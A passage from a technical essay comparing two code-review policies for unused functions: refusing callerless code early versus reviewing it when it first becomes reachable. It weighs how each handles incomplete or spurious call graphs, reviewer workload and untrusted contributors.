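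Early refusal has no such advantage with spurious edges. If the graph includes a call that can never happen, the early check accepts the called function and the late check treats it as already in use. Running both checks on the same graph therefore adds no protection, which is another reason to use a strict graph.

Lost context is another reason to refuse uncalled code early, although there seems to be no study of how much reviewers forget or how much it matters. If a function gets its first caller six months after it was added, the reviewer may have moved to another team. If an AI agent wrote the function, that session will be long over. An exemption record preserves the reason for the function, but probably not the discussion about how it should work.

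Early refusal and late review require a similar amount of reading from reviewers. In the earlier example of 74 new methods a week without a caller, about a fifth, or 15, eventually gain one. Reviewers read those 15 when they arrive with their callers under early refusal, or at their first use under late review. But late review without early refusal also lets in the other 59, which add up to about 3,070 a year unless somebody deletes them. These unused methods can mislead readers or help an attacker who has found another weakness.

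Late review also happens at worse times. The one-line patch might be an urgent repair, and the reviewer now has to read 181 lines before approving it. The total could be several thousand lines, and a single call can't be split into smaller patches, so the reviewer will be tempted to skim. Nobody appears to have published figures on how large these sets of code usually are, so a project should record their sizes for a few weeks before it blocks any patches.

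| Situation | Early refusal | Late review |
|---|---|---|
| The graph lacks the only call to a function | Refuses a function that is in use | Lets the function start running without review |
| The graph has a call that can never happen | Accepts the function | Treats the function as already in use |
| The unused function is older than the rule | Does nothing | Shows it at its first use |
| An honest caller will arrive later | Delays the function or requires an exemption | Accepts the function now and reviews it later |
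| New data activates a branch | Does nothing | Does nothing |

A project with untrusted producers should run both. In an old program full of unused code, it makes sense to start with the late check, because it requires no prior cleanup. In a new program, early refusal should come first, and it greatly reduces the work of the late check. If every function was reachable before a patch, the newly reachable set can contain only functions that the patch adds, which the reviewer is reading anyway. When an old function appears in the set, it had an exemption, had lost its last caller, or was already in use through a call missing from the graph.
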